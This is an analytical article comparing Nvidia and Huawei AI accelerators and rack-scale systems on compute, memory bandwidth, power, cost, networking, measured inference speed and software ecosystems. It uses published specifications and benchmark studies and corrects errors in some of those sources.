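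These ratios describe what a buyer gets, not what each company spends to make a chip. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026. If that margin applied to the B300, making one would cost about $10,000. If Huawei's margin on a $20,000 chip were 50%, its production cost would also be $10,000, and the gap per dollar of production cost would return to 6.75. Huawei's true margin could be higher or lower, but a price comparison understates Nvidia's technical lead because Nvidia's prices include a large profit. The price comparison also has little practical use for a Chinese company that can't legally buy a B300.

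The gap per watt is harder to estimate. The B300 version rated at 13.5 PFLOPS draws up to about 1,100 watts, which works out to 12 TFLOPS per watt at FP4. For Ascend chips, Epoch AI says only that they draw "hundreds of watts". The 950's power use can be estimated by comparison with the H100, which draws up to 700 watts and delivers 2.8 TFLOPS per watt at FP8. A 950 with the same efficiency would draw about 350 watts, making the gap with the B300 about 2.2 at FP4. But the 950 comes from a less advanced factory than the H100, so it is probably less efficient. If it drew 700 watts, the gap would be 4.3. A range of two to four is therefore reasonable until there are independent measurements of the chip's power use.

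Nvidia's past progress suggests that Huawei may lag further in performance per watt than in performance per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's data-centre GPUs improved faster per watt than per dollar from the mid-2000s to 2025, because their prices rose much faster than their power use. A rival whose chips resemble Nvidia's older ones would therefore be further behind per watt. But energy efficiency may matter less to Chinese buyers. McGuire judges that China equals or surpasses the US in electricity generation, so an operator there may find it easier to power an inefficient chip than to obtain an efficient one.

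Nvidia claims a much larger improvement for Rubin, with 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the Blackwell generation, which includes the B300. Rubin's peak speed is 2.6 times the B300's, so it would have to draw less than half as much power for peak arithmetic alone to explain that figure. The claim must also reflect gains elsewhere, such as in memory, networking or software, so it shouldn't be multiplied by the gap between the B300 and the 950.

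### Common errors

Using sparse figures is the easiest way to inflate a gap. Nvidia advertises Rubin at 50 PFLOPS, and dividing that by the 950's 2 PFLOPS gives a ratio of 25 instead of 17.5. For the H100, the sparse figure doubles the TPP to nearly 31,700 and makes the chip look four times as powerful as the 950 instead of twice. Someone can also double a chip's TPP by accident by entering a datasheet's TFLOPS in place of MacTOPS and keeping the 2 in the formula. This mistake cancels out of the ratio if it is made for both chips, but it doubles or halves the gap if it is made for only one.

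Comparing chips at different precisions can overstate or understate the gap. The B300's FP4 speed is 13.5 times the 950's FP8 speed, which is twice the gap when both chips are measured at FP4. Dividing the B300's FP8 speed by the 950's FP4 speed gives a ratio of only 2.5.

Comparing one company's die with another's package is a subtler mistake. The legal definition adds up all the processing units on an integrated circuit, and the figures in the tables above are for whole packages. The 910C, the 950, the B300 and Rubin all have two main logic dies. Comparing a B300 with a single 910C die would give a gap of about 8.5, double the correct 4.3. Nvidia's naming has made this mistake easier to make. The company announced its Rubin rack in 2025 as the NVL144, counting dies, and renamed it the NVL72 in 2026, counting packages. Dividing the rack's total speed by 144 gives only half the real performance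 of each Rubin GPU.

Even correct peak figures can mislead if they are treated as sustained speeds. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that the 910C performs 60% as well as the H100, although its TPP is 80% as high. Relative to the H100, the 910C therefore delivers about three-quarters of the performance its specification suggests. If the B300 gets as close to its peak as the H100 does, the same correction would widen its lead over the 910C from 4.3 times to 5.7 times. McGuire also describes DeepSeek's result as the H100 being 60% better, but if the 910C performs 60% as well as the H100, the H100 is 67% better.

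The correction shouldn't be applied to the 950, because that chip has a different design and newer software, and its support for SIMT may make it easier to use fully. It could come closer to its peak than the 910C did, or fall further short.

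## Measuring the gap in memory

Two specifications of an accelerator's memory matter for measuring the lead. Capacity, in gigabytes, limits how large a model and how many users' conversations the chip can hold. Bandwidth, in terabytes per second, limits how fast the chip can read them. A model can need a lot of one and little of the other. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, contain many sub-networks but use only a few for each token, so one with 1 trillion weights might use 32 billion per token. At eight bits per weight, it would fill 1,000 GB of memory, but the chips would read only 32 GB to produce a token for one user.

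Bandwidth caps the speed at which a model writes text, because the chips must read the weights again for every token:

$$\text{maximum tokens per second} = \frac{\text{bytes per second}}{\text{bytes read per token}}$$

If a model uses all of its 70 billion weights for every token, and each weight is stored in eight bits, the chip must read 70 GB per token. Huawei's Ascend 950DT reads 4,000 GB a second, so a single user gets at most 4,000 / 70 = 57 tokens a second. Nvidia's B300 reads 8,000 GB a second, which raises the limit to 114. Storing the weights in four bits would double both limits, and the B300's would still be twice as high.

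### Current chips

The last column applies this formula to the 70 GB model.

| Chip | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Maximum tokens per second, one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 | 19.2 | 274 |
| Nvidia B300 | 270 | 8 | 114 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 | 4.8 | 69 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 144 or 96 | 4 | 57 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 | 3.2 | 46 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 128 or 112 | 1.6 or 1.4 | 23 or 20 |

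The 910C's figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. Some sources list 288 GB of memory for the B300, but Del Sozzo and colleagues derived 270 GB from the specifications of Nvidia's eight-GPU server.

Rubin's memory bandwidth is lower than Nvidia first announced. The company promised 22 TB/s, a figure many comparisons still use, but *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reports that Nvidia quietly edited the specification sheet in the autumn. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* gives the new figure as 19.2 TB/s per GPU in the 72-GPU rack, with memory capacity and arithmetic performance unchanged. Nvidia cut the eight-GPU server further, to 130 TB/s of bandwidth and 2 TB of memory in total, or about 16 TB/s and 250 GB per GPU.

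Huawei announced the 950DT with 144 GB of memory, but its *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* and *Atlas 650E Server Specifications* both list 96 GB per chip, still at 4 TB/s. Epoch AI infers that the smaller version has shorter memory stacks, with eight layers instead of twelve. The 96 GB chips are unlikely to be faulty 144 GB chips with one of their four stacks disabled, because those would have 108 GB and only 3 TB/s. The same product pages imply peak FP4 speeds of 1.78 and 1.56 PFLOPS per chip, below the advertised 2 PFLOPS.

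The missing 48 GB has a disproportionate effect because the model's weights take up a fixed amount of space. With 70 GB of weights on a 96 GB chip, 26 GB remains for users' key-value caches, enough for 20 users at 1.3 GB per 4,000-token conversation. A B300 has room for about 150. If each chip rereads everything in its memory for every round of tokens, the B300 produces 5.4 times as many tokens per second in total, despite having only twice the bandwidth. Most of this penalty disappears when several chips share one copy of the model. For eight-chip servers, the same calculation gives the B300 a lead of 2.1 times, ignoring the time the chips spend communicating. Limited capacity therefore handicaps the 950DT seriously in small installations but only slightly in large ones.

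### A smaller gap than in processing power

The B300 has twice the 950DT's memory bandwidth but 6.75 times its FP4 throughput. Rubin has 4.8 times the bandwidth and 17.5 times the throughput. The H200, which Nvidia introduced in 2023, has only 1.2 times the 950DT's bandwidth.

Huawei does better still on bandwidth per dollar. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, the B300 and the 950DT both provide 0.2 GB/s per dollar. The $20,000 assumed for the 950DT may now be too low. Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20–50% in September 2026, according to Reuters reporting cited in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). A rise of that size on $20,000 would mean the B300 provides 1.2 to 1.5 times as much bandwidth per dollar as the 950DT. Rubin would beat both chips at their assumed prices unless it cost more than $96,000.

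The gap is smaller in memory mainly because memory improves more slowly than arithmetic everywhere. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory capacity of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 3.29 years from 2007 to 2025 and their bandwidth every 3.41 years, while FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years. For only the best GPU of each year, memory doubled about every 2.7 years and FP16 speed every 1.3.

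At the growth rates for the whole range, a company four years behind Nvidia would trail by a factor of $2^{4/1.43} \approx 7$ in arithmetic but only $2^{4/3.41} \approx 2.3$ in bandwidth. The B300's actual leads are close to these, at 6.75 and 2 times. We'd therefore expect a small bandwidth gap if Huawei trailed by the same number of years on both measures, even if it weren't unusually good at memory.

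The near-tie on price has a similar explanation. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth per dollar rose by 7.8% a year, against 40.8% for FP16 speed per dollar. Over four years, bandwidth per dollar would grow by a factor of 1.35 and FP16 speed per dollar by a factor of 3.9. A buyer who cares only about bandwidth therefore loses little by using an older design.

Memory has progressed more slowly partly because of geometry. In a conventional package, data enters and leaves through the edges of the logic die. Doubling the die's width quadruples the area available for arithmetic units but only doubles the length of the edges. Huawei calls this the "N²-vs-N" problem, and it applies to Nvidia too. Designers can get around it with faster connections, or eventually by stacking memory directly on the logic.

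### HBM generations and China's position

Each generation of HBM delivers more bandwidth per stack. Dividing a chip's memory bandwidth by its number of stacks shows this progress most clearly.

| Chip | Memory | Stacks | Bandwidth per stack (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | HBM2E | 8 | 0.4 |
| H100 | HBM3 | 5 | 0.67 |
| H200 | HBM3E | 6 | 0.8 |
| B300 | HBM3E | 8 | 1.0 |
| Rubin | HBM4 | 8 | 2.4 |
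| Ascend 950DT | Huawei's HiZQ 2.0 | 4 | 1.0 |

On paper, each memory stack in the 950DT is as fast as one in the B300, so the B300's lead comes entirely from having twice as many. Rubin leads because it has more stacks and uses a newer generation of memory.

Three companies dominate HBM. Popa cites estimates that SK Hynix had 50% of global HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. China's CXMT is the fourth-largest maker of ordinary memory, with 10% of that market, so its difficulty is with HBM in particular.

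CXMT is now moving to HBM3E. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that the company was making small quantities of it. In late October, Reuters' sources said CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. They said only 20–30% of its output was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. One source said that in tests the memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 than its HBM3E.

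CXMT's memory is one generation behind the HBM4 in Nvidia's Rubin by name, but two behind by performance. Epoch AI also judges the gap to be two generations. Nvidia began shipping chips with HBM3 in 2022 and with HBM3E in 2024, so CXMT trails by roughly two years going by the label, or four going by the test result. The test result is more relevant to a chip's speed, but it comes from one anonymous person's account.

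Low yields also make taller stacks harder to build, since one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. Suppose 30% of CXMT's eight-layer stacks work and each layer fails independently. Then each layer succeeds 86% of the time, and only 16% of twelve-layer stacks would work. If 70% of SK Hynix's eight-layer stacks work, the same calculation gives 59% for twelve layers. Manufacturers test dies before stacking them, so the real penalty is probably smaller, but it would help explain why Huawei's product pages list the 96 GB version of the 950DT.

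The source of the 950DT's memory is less clear. The HBM3 standard allows about 0.82 TB/s per stack, so four ordinary stacks would provide 3.3 TB/s, less than the 4 TB/s that Huawei lists. Huawei may have got more bandwidth from Chinese memory with a custom design, or it may be using some smuggled foreign HBM3E. CXMT's volume production of HBM3E probably didn't supply the first chips, because Huawei planned to put the 950DT on its cloud service months before that production was due to begin, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026). Epoch AI assumes in its model that the 2026 chips contain a mixture of Chinese and smuggled memory. Until someone takes a 950DT apart, its bandwidth is good evidence of Huawei's design ability but weaker evidence of what Chinese factories can make.

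### Why the 950PR has slower memory

The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C. The 910C used imported HBM, largely from stocks that Chinese firms built up before the US restricted sales in December 2024. Chinese factories couldn't yet make enough HBM to replace these imports, so Huawei chose memory for the 950PR that was easier to get.

Huawei describes the choice as a way to save customers money. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech by one of the company's leaders, calls the 950PR's memory, HiBL 1.0, a low-cost form of HBM. Epoch AI doubts that it is HBM at all. In an image that supposedly shows the chip, the memory modules are large and too far from the logic dies for HBM, and the bandwidth is closer to that of LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones and laptops. Alternatively, CXMT might have designed memory for Huawei that falls between HBM and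 LPDDR. Huawei's explanation is compatible with a shortage of HBM, because a shortage makes cheaper memory more attractive.

Xu said Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and for recommendation systems, which choose the products or posts a user sees. The chip is well suited to prefill. For a 4,000-token prompt, the 70 GB model requires 560 trillion operations, which take 560 milliseconds at the chip's peak FP8 speed of 1 PFLOPS. Reading the weights takes only 44 milliseconds and can happen at the same time. The 950DT would read the weights in 18 milliseconds but finish the prompt no sooner, because it has the same logic.

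The 950PR is slower at decode. It would give a single user at most 23 tokens a second, against 57 from the 950DT and 46 from the older 910C. An operator with both 950 models can process prompts on 950PRs and pass the caches to 950DTs, which generate the answers. This frees the 950DTs for work that needs their scarcer memory. A customer who can get only 950PRs has to use them for decode as well, despite their low speed.

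*Ascend 910*, an online reference page on Huawei's accelerators, reports that the Atlas 350, a card that went on sale in March 2026, uses a reduced version of the 950PR with 112 GB of memory and 1.4 TB/s of bandwidth. TrendForce relays a comparison in which the card has 1.16 times the memory capacity of Nvidia's H20 and generates some kinds of content up to 60% faster. The comparison omits memory bandwidth, which is nearly three times as high on the H20, at 4 TB/s.

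### When to use each measure

The H20 shows how much the choice of measure matters. McGuire calculates that the H200 has over six times the H20's processing power, but it has only 1.2 times the bandwidth. The two chips are almost equally fast when generating a long answer for a single user, but the H20 is far worse for training or for processing long prompts. The H20 also has the same memory capacity and bandwidth as the 96 GB 950DT, which does more than three times as much arithmetic.

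The roofline model shows when the gap between chips depends on memory bandwidth and when it depends on arithmetic speed. At FP4, the 950DT can do 500 operations in the time it takes to read a byte. The B300 can do about 1,700 and Rubin about 1,800. If a task needs fewer than 500 operations per byte, memory bandwidth limits all three chips, so the gap equals the ratio of their bandwidths. Above about 1,800, arithmetic speed limits all three.

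In decode, a four-bit weight occupies half a byte and needs two operations per user, so every user in a batch adds four operations per byte. Ignoring the caches, the gaps are:

| Users in a batch | Operations per byte | B300's lead over the 950DT | Rubin's lead over the 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 4.8 |
| 125 | 500 | 2 | 4.8 |
| 250 | 1,000 | 4 | 9.6 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 6.75 | 17.5 |

In practice, decode usually stays nearer the top of the table than the batch size suggests, because the chip must also read each user's cache. Mixture-of-experts models have a similar effect. If each token uses one sixteenth of the experts, a batch of 500 users gives each expert only about 31 tokens each time the chip reads that expert's weights. Bandwidth is therefore the better measure of the lead for most chatbots and AI agents while they generate text, especially when users want fast answers or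 have long conversations.

Processing power is the better measure for prefill and most of training, though McGuire points out that training also needs high bandwidth. Memory capacity matters most when a buyer has few chips or the model barely fits.

A service that does both kinds of work needs a combination of the two gaps, and a simple average is wrong. Suppose that a 950DT spends half its time on prefill and half on decode. A B300 would finish the prefill in 1/6.75 of the time and the decode in half the time, so its overall lead would be

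$$\frac{1}{0.5/6.75 + 0.5/2} \approx 3.1$$

The simple average of the two gaps is 4.4. For Rubin, the same calculation gives 7.5, while the simple average is 11.2. The slower-improving part of the job dominates the total, so an estimate based only on processing power overstates how much faster Nvidia's chips would run such a service.

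## Testing what whole systems deliver

Large models run on many chips at once. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, has 671 billion weights, which fill 671 GB at eight bits each. Just holding it takes three of Nvidia's B300s or seven of Huawei's 96 GB Ascend 950DTs, and a commercial service uses far more. The speed of such a system is

$$\text{delivered speed} = \text{number of chips} \times \text{peak speed per chip} \times \text{share of peak used}$$

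A chip's specifications give only the middle term. The share of peak falls when chips wait for data from one another, or when software schedules their work badly. Epoch AI cites tests by SemiAnalysis of the GB300 NVL72, Nvidia's rack of 72 B300s. Each GPU produced 1,920 tokens a second with the serving program vLLM and 9,228 with another, SGLang, while each user received about 35 tokens a second in both cases. That 4.8-fold difference, from software alone, is larger than the B300's twofold lead over the 950DT in memory bandwidth.

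How much the chips must communicate depends on how developers divide the work. In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes different text, so during training the groups combine their results only once per step. Tensor parallelism splits individual multiplications across chips, which must then exchange partial results at every layer of the model. Expert parallelism puts a model's experts on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs. Tensor and expert parallelism work well only over a fast network, so engineers usually keep them inside a scale-up domain, the group of chips connected by a system's fastest network.

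### CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's 72-GPU rack

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips in one scale-up domain. It fills 16 racks, 12 for the chips and four for network switches. Nvidia's counterpart at the time, the GB200 NVL72, was a single rack with 72 B200 chips, the predecessors of the B300. The White House later relied on the example of CloudMatrix when it decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China.

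Most of the figures below come from *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* in Tom's Hardware, which took them from SemiAnalysis. The arithmetic is for BF16, a 16-bit format that runs at the same speed as FP16.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Dense 16-bit arithmetic (PFLOPS) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory capacity (TB) | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
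| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| HBM stacks | 3,072 | 576 | 5.3 |
| Electric power (kW) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |

Huawei's 384 chips at 780 TFLOPS each provide a total of 300 PFLOPS, while Nvidia's 72 chips at 2,500 TFLOPS each provide 180 PFLOPS. Each Huawei chip is less than a third as fast as Nvidia's, but Huawei uses more than five times as many. Tom's Hardware mistakenly says Huawei's total is 166% higher than Nvidia's, when it is 67% higher.

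Huawei's system uses more electricity to achieve this advantage. CloudMatrix draws 559 kW for 300 PFLOPS, or 1.86 kW per PFLOPS, while Nvidia's rack draws 145 kW for 180 PFLOPS, or 0.81 kW per PFLOPS. CloudMatrix therefore needs 2.3 times as much power per PFLOPS. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), the original SemiAnalysis study, puts the ratio at 2.5.

A 16-bit comparison leaves out the work that Nvidia's newer chips do best. The 910C has no FP8 circuits, but it can process INT8 (eight-bit whole numbers) at about 1,500 trillion operations a second, twice its 16-bit speed. That gives CloudMatrix about 578 quadrillion eight-bit operations a second, still 1.6 times the GB200 rack's roughly 360 quadrillion. The 910C gets no faster at four bits, while Nvidia's next rack, the GB300, reaches 972 quadrillion FP4 operations a second (72 chips at 13.5 quadrillion each),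 or 1.7 times CloudMatrix's eight-bit speed. Huawei therefore led in total arithmetic in early 2025, but the lead didn't last for customers whose models run well at FP4.

Cost is harder to compare. TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reports that a CloudMatrix sells for about $8 million, or $27,000 per PFLOPS at 16 bits. A GB200 rack would match that at $4.8 million. At Epoch AI's assumed $40,000 per B300, 72 GPUs cost $2.9 million, and a rack also needs processors, switches and cooling. Nvidia's rack is probably cheaper per operation unless those extras add almost $2 million. To match CloudMatrix per unit of memory bandwidth, the rack would have to sell for only $3.75 million, so the two systems could be close on that measure.

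The extra electricity adds little to the system's total cost. Tom's Hardware reports that power cost $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions in 2025. At that price, running a CloudMatrix at full power for a year costs about $274,000. Powering the same 300 PFLOPS at Nvidia's efficiency would cost about $119,000. The annual difference is roughly 2% of the CloudMatrix's purchase price.

### The 8,192-chip SuperPoD

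Huawei planned a domain 21 times as large for the Ascend 950 generation. TechNode's *Huawei launches new SuperPoDs and SuperClusters at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025) describes the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 chips, and a successor with 15,488. TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* gives the Atlas 950's peak as 8 exaflops (EFLOPS, or thousands of PFLOPS) at FP8 and 16 at FP4. The Atlas 950 would take up about 1,000 square metres. According to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*, 128 of its 160 cabinets hold 64 chips each, and the other 32 hold communications equipment.

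Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, compared the SuperPoD with the rack for Nvidia's Rubin, then called the NVL144. According to TrendForce, Xu said the SuperPoD has 56.8 times as many chips and 6.7 times the computing power. But the 144 in the rack's name counts dies. If packages are counted for both systems, Huawei uses 114 times as many, so each Rubin package has about 17 times the computing power of an Ascend package.

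The SuperPoD also takes up much more floor space than Nvidia racks of similar speed. Peddie's *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn't so super* compares its 16 EFLOPS in 160 cabinets with 18 EFLOPS in five Nvidia racks. The Nvidia figure works out to 3.6 EFLOPS per rack, which matches the FP4 figure in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* and assumes Rubin's advertised 50 PFLOPS. At Rubin's dense speed of 35 PFLOPS, a rack delivers 2.52 EFLOPS, and matching the SuperPoD would take seven racks.

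Nvidia's GB300 rack and Huawei's CloudMatrix both have non-blocking networks, in which every chip can send data at full speed to any other while all the rest do the same. That speed is 900 GB a second per chip in the GB300 rack and about 400 GB a second in CloudMatrix. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, a paper from Huawei and the Chinese AI company SiliconFlow, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that moving data between CloudMatrix's eight-chip servers is less than 3% slower than moving it within one.

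Huawei can't do this across 8,192 chips, so it built a hierarchy. Epoch AI describes three levels: 64 chips in a cabinet, 16 cabinets in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods in the full system. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections. Data for a distant chip makes several hops through links shared with other traffic, any of which may be congested. Huawei's figure of 1 TB a second per chip in each direction is how fast a chip can send data into the network. The data could arrive at a distant chip at a much lower rate.

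Two unpublished figures would show how much lower. Pairwise bandwidth is the speed between any two chips, and bisection bandwidth is the total rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other. In a non-blocking network of 8,192 chips, half of them could send 4,096 TB a second to the rest. The SuperPoD's bisection bandwidth must be lower, and without the actual figure nobody outside Huawei can say how the system would perform on a job that spans all of it.

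Nvidia's design has a weak point of its own at the edge of the rack, where the speed per GPU drops from 900 GB a second to 100. Suppose that a GPU sends 10% of its data to other racks, and that the local and distant transfers take place one after the other. Its average speed is then

$$\frac{1}{0.9/900 + 0.1/100} = 500 \text{ GB per second}$$

If only 1% of the data leaves the rack, the average is about 830. Both companies therefore depend on software that keeps heavy traffic local, and Huawei's software has several boundaries to manage, compared with one for Nvidia's.

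### The version on sale

The SuperPoD that customers can buy seems to be much smaller than the one Huawei announced. Huawei's product page lists a maximum of 1,024 chips. A September 2026 Xinhua news agency report, *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), gives the same limit for the 950 generation. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that 950-generation SuperPoDs have entered commercial use, probably in this smaller version.

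The difference changes the comparison with Nvidia. The product page lists 58.8 PFLOPS at FP8 and 114.1 PFLOPS at FP4 for each 64-chip cabinet, and a full system has 16 cabinets.

| | Atlas 950 SuperPoD as announced | Atlas 950 SuperPoD as listed | Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8,192 | 1,024 | 72 |
| FP8 arithmetic (EFLOPS) | 8 | 0.94 | 1.2 |
| Dense FP4 arithmetic (EFLOPS) | 16 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
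| Memory capacity (TB) | over 1,000 | 98 | 21 |
| Network speed per chip, each way (TB/s) | 1.0 | 0.84 | 1.8 |

The largest SuperPoD that Huawei lists therefore has less arithmetic capacity than a single Rubin rack, but nearly five times the memory. Anyone who claims that Huawei's systems outperform Nvidia's should specify which SuperPoD they mean.

Energy efficiency has probably got worse since CloudMatrix. Huawei says a cabinet uses about 100 kW, or 1.7 kW per PFLOPS at FP8. That is 4.2 times the GB200 rack's figure of about 0.4 kW, whereas CloudMatrix used about 2.4 times as much as the GB200 at eight bits. The 100 kW may be a maximum that the cabinet seldom reaches. But a decline in efficiency would make sense, because TSMC made most of the 910C's logic and SMIC probably makes the 950's.

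Huawei has also scaled back the successor, from 15,488 chips to 4,096. Each chip is about twice as fast, so the successor's 8 EFLOPS at FP8 would still equal what Huawei first promised for the 8,192-chip system. The successor uses a new kind of optical link that sits within a few centimetres of the chip. 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), which carries Huawei's publicity text, says that 5,500 of these units replace 48,000 ordinary optical modules and save more than 550 kW. An entire CloudMatrix draws about that much, which gives an idea of how much power it takes to connect thousands of weak chips by conventional means.

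### Work that suits a large domain

Serving mixture-of-experts models is the most promising use. Spreading the experts over hundreds of chips leaves each chip with few weights to store and read, which helps make up for its limited speed. Zuo and colleagues spread DeepSeek-R1 over 320 dies, with one expert on each. The chips have to exchange many messages, but most are tiny. Epoch AI cites a Huawei figure that 96% of them are two bytes long. The number of messages a chip can handle each second therefore matters more than the bandwidth of its links.

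Tensor parallelism over long distances works poorly on the hierarchy because the chips have to wait for one another at every layer of the model. So does any job whose heavy traffic the software can't confine to a cabinet or pod.

Nvidia's customers have less need for a huge domain. A model with 10 trillion weights, the size that Huawei says developers are now approaching, takes up 10 TB at eight bits and would fit in one GB300 rack, which has about 20 TB of memory. Training often uses about 16 bytes per weight, because the system also stores the corrections it is making to the model, so the same model would need 160 TB. That would take about eight GB300 racks, with slower connections between them, or two of the SuperPoDs that Huawei lists. A bigger domain could therefore be an advantage in training.

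Huawei's evidence for that advantage is a simulation. It compares model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of peak computing performance that goes into useful training work. Huawei says that a 100,000-chip cluster of 4,000-chip SuperPoDs achieves 2.75 times the MFU of one made from eight-chip servers, where communication takes up more than 40% of training time. Those numbers are hard to reconcile, because removing communication that takes 40% of the time would make training only 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 times as fast. A 2.75-fold gain would require communication to take up at least 64% of the time, or some other source of improvement. Eight-chip servers are also a weak baseline, since Nvidia's current racks connect 72 chips.

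### Measured speeds

The most quoted measurement is DeepSeek's finding that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. McGuire and *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) both repeat it without saying which model DeepSeek ran, at what precision or on how many chips. The figure is useful for roughly adjusting the 910C's specifications downward, but readers can't check it or tell which kinds of work it applies to.

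DeepSeek's 60% figure is also easy to misuse, because it compares real performance rather than theoretical peaks. Blablová and Rahman apply it to the H100's theoretical 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOPS and get 593, which would be about 80% of the 910C's own peak of 752. But they also report that the H100 reaches 700–750 TFLOPS in tests. Sixty percent of that is 420–450, or 56–60% of the 910C's peak, while the H100 reaches 71–76% of its own. If DeepSeek's result applies to this kind of arithmetic, the 910C uses less of its capacity than the H100 does, but the article's calculation implies the opposite.

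Zuo and colleagues give much more detail, and their results are better for Huawei. They served DeepSeek-R1 at INT8 on 256 of the chips in a CloudMatrix, using 96 for prefill and 160 for decode. Prompts were about 4,000 tokens long. They compared their speeds with published results for the H100 and for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips.

The shares of peak in the table are estimates. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion weights for each token, which takes about 74 billion operations. Each share is that number multiplied by tokens per second and divided by the chip's eight-bit peak. This slightly understates the share because it leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones.

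| System | Prefill (tokens/s per chip) | Share of peak | Decode (tokens/s per chip) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C, Zuo and colleagues | 5,655 | 28% | 1,943 | 10% |
| H100 with SGLang | 6,288 | 24% | 2,172 | 8% |
| H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 15% | 1,850 | 7% |
| H800, DeepSeek's test profile | 7,839 | 29% | 2,325 | 9% |

The 910C reached 90% of the H100's speed in prefill and 89% in decode, well above DeepSeek's figure of 60%. Careful tuning for one model probably explains part of the difference. Huawei's engineers wrote special software for DeepSeek-R1 and converted the model to INT8. Its scores on 16 benchmarks stayed close to those of DeepSeek's own service. A customer with a new model and no help from Huawei shouldn't expect the same speed.

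The comparison also has weaknesses. Nobody ran the systems side by side, and batch sizes and response times differed. In decode, the 910C served 96 users at once, while the H100 served 128. Both results relied on a technique that guesses an extra token in advance, with an assumed 70% of guesses correct.

Decode speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, so it should be compared per unit of bandwidth rather than per TFLOPS. The H100 produces 648 tokens per second for each terabyte per second of bandwidth, and the 910C produces 607. Zuo and colleagues emphasise speed per TFLOPS, on which the 910C leads by 1.29 to 1.10. It leads on that measure because it has 24% less peak arithmetic than the H100, which decode barely uses, but only 4% less memory bandwidth.

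The 910C produces far less total output when it has to respond faster. When Zuo and colleagues cut the time allowed for each token from 50 milliseconds to 15, the number of users per chip fell from 96 to eight and total output fell to 538 tokens a second. Any benchmark that gives tokens per chip without the speed each user gets is therefore incomplete.

These results compare Huawei's 2025 system with an Nvidia chip from 2022. MiniMax's result for its M4 model covers the 950DT, but it comes from the model's developer and compares different models. SemiAnalysis's tests of the GB300 are independent, but they cover only Nvidia hardware, and a ratio of the two results would mix different models and response times. Epoch AI judged in 2026 that there was too little evidence from production use to show that Huawei's systems make up for its weaker chips. A test of the 950DT and B300 on the same model,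 at the same speed per user, would be more useful than any of these figures.

### CUDA and CANN

Nvidia introduced its CUDA platform in 2007, more than a decade before Huawei's equivalent, CANN, appeared. Both sit between the chip and the programs developers use, such as PyTorch, and supply tested routines for common operations. A developer whose model needs only those routines may have little to change when switching to Huawei, but one who has written custom code for Nvidia's chips has to rewrite and retune it.

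This may be why accounts of CANN differ so much. Zuo and colleagues call moving existing work to it "almost friction-free". Blablová and Rahman report that developers find it unstable and poorly documented, with frequent crashes. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and the speech-technology company iFlytek to help them convert their code, which suggests the move was considerably difficult.

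In the best-known failure, Epoch AI reports, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. Yet Zuo and colleagues served DeepSeek's earlier R1 model efficiently. The two results are compatible because training tolerates failures much less well than serving does. If a server crashes while answering questions, some users are interrupted, but other servers can take over its work. In training, thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks, and one failure can stop them all. If each chip failed once in 50,000 hours, a 10,000-chip run would have a failure every five hours on average.

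Chinese companies have divided their work accordingly. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training, according to Blablová and Rahman. Developers used Western hardware to train more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024.

Training on Ascend chips is possible, though. iFlytek's Spark 3.5, released in January 2024, was reportedly the first large language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware, and the company followed it with a reasoning model, Spark X1. By September 2026 Huawei counted more than 40 models trained on Ascend chips and CANN, but that count does not show how large the models were. As of mid-2025, the training runs Huawei had disclosed for its own models used only several thousand chips each, while the largest runs elsewhere used hundreds of thousands.

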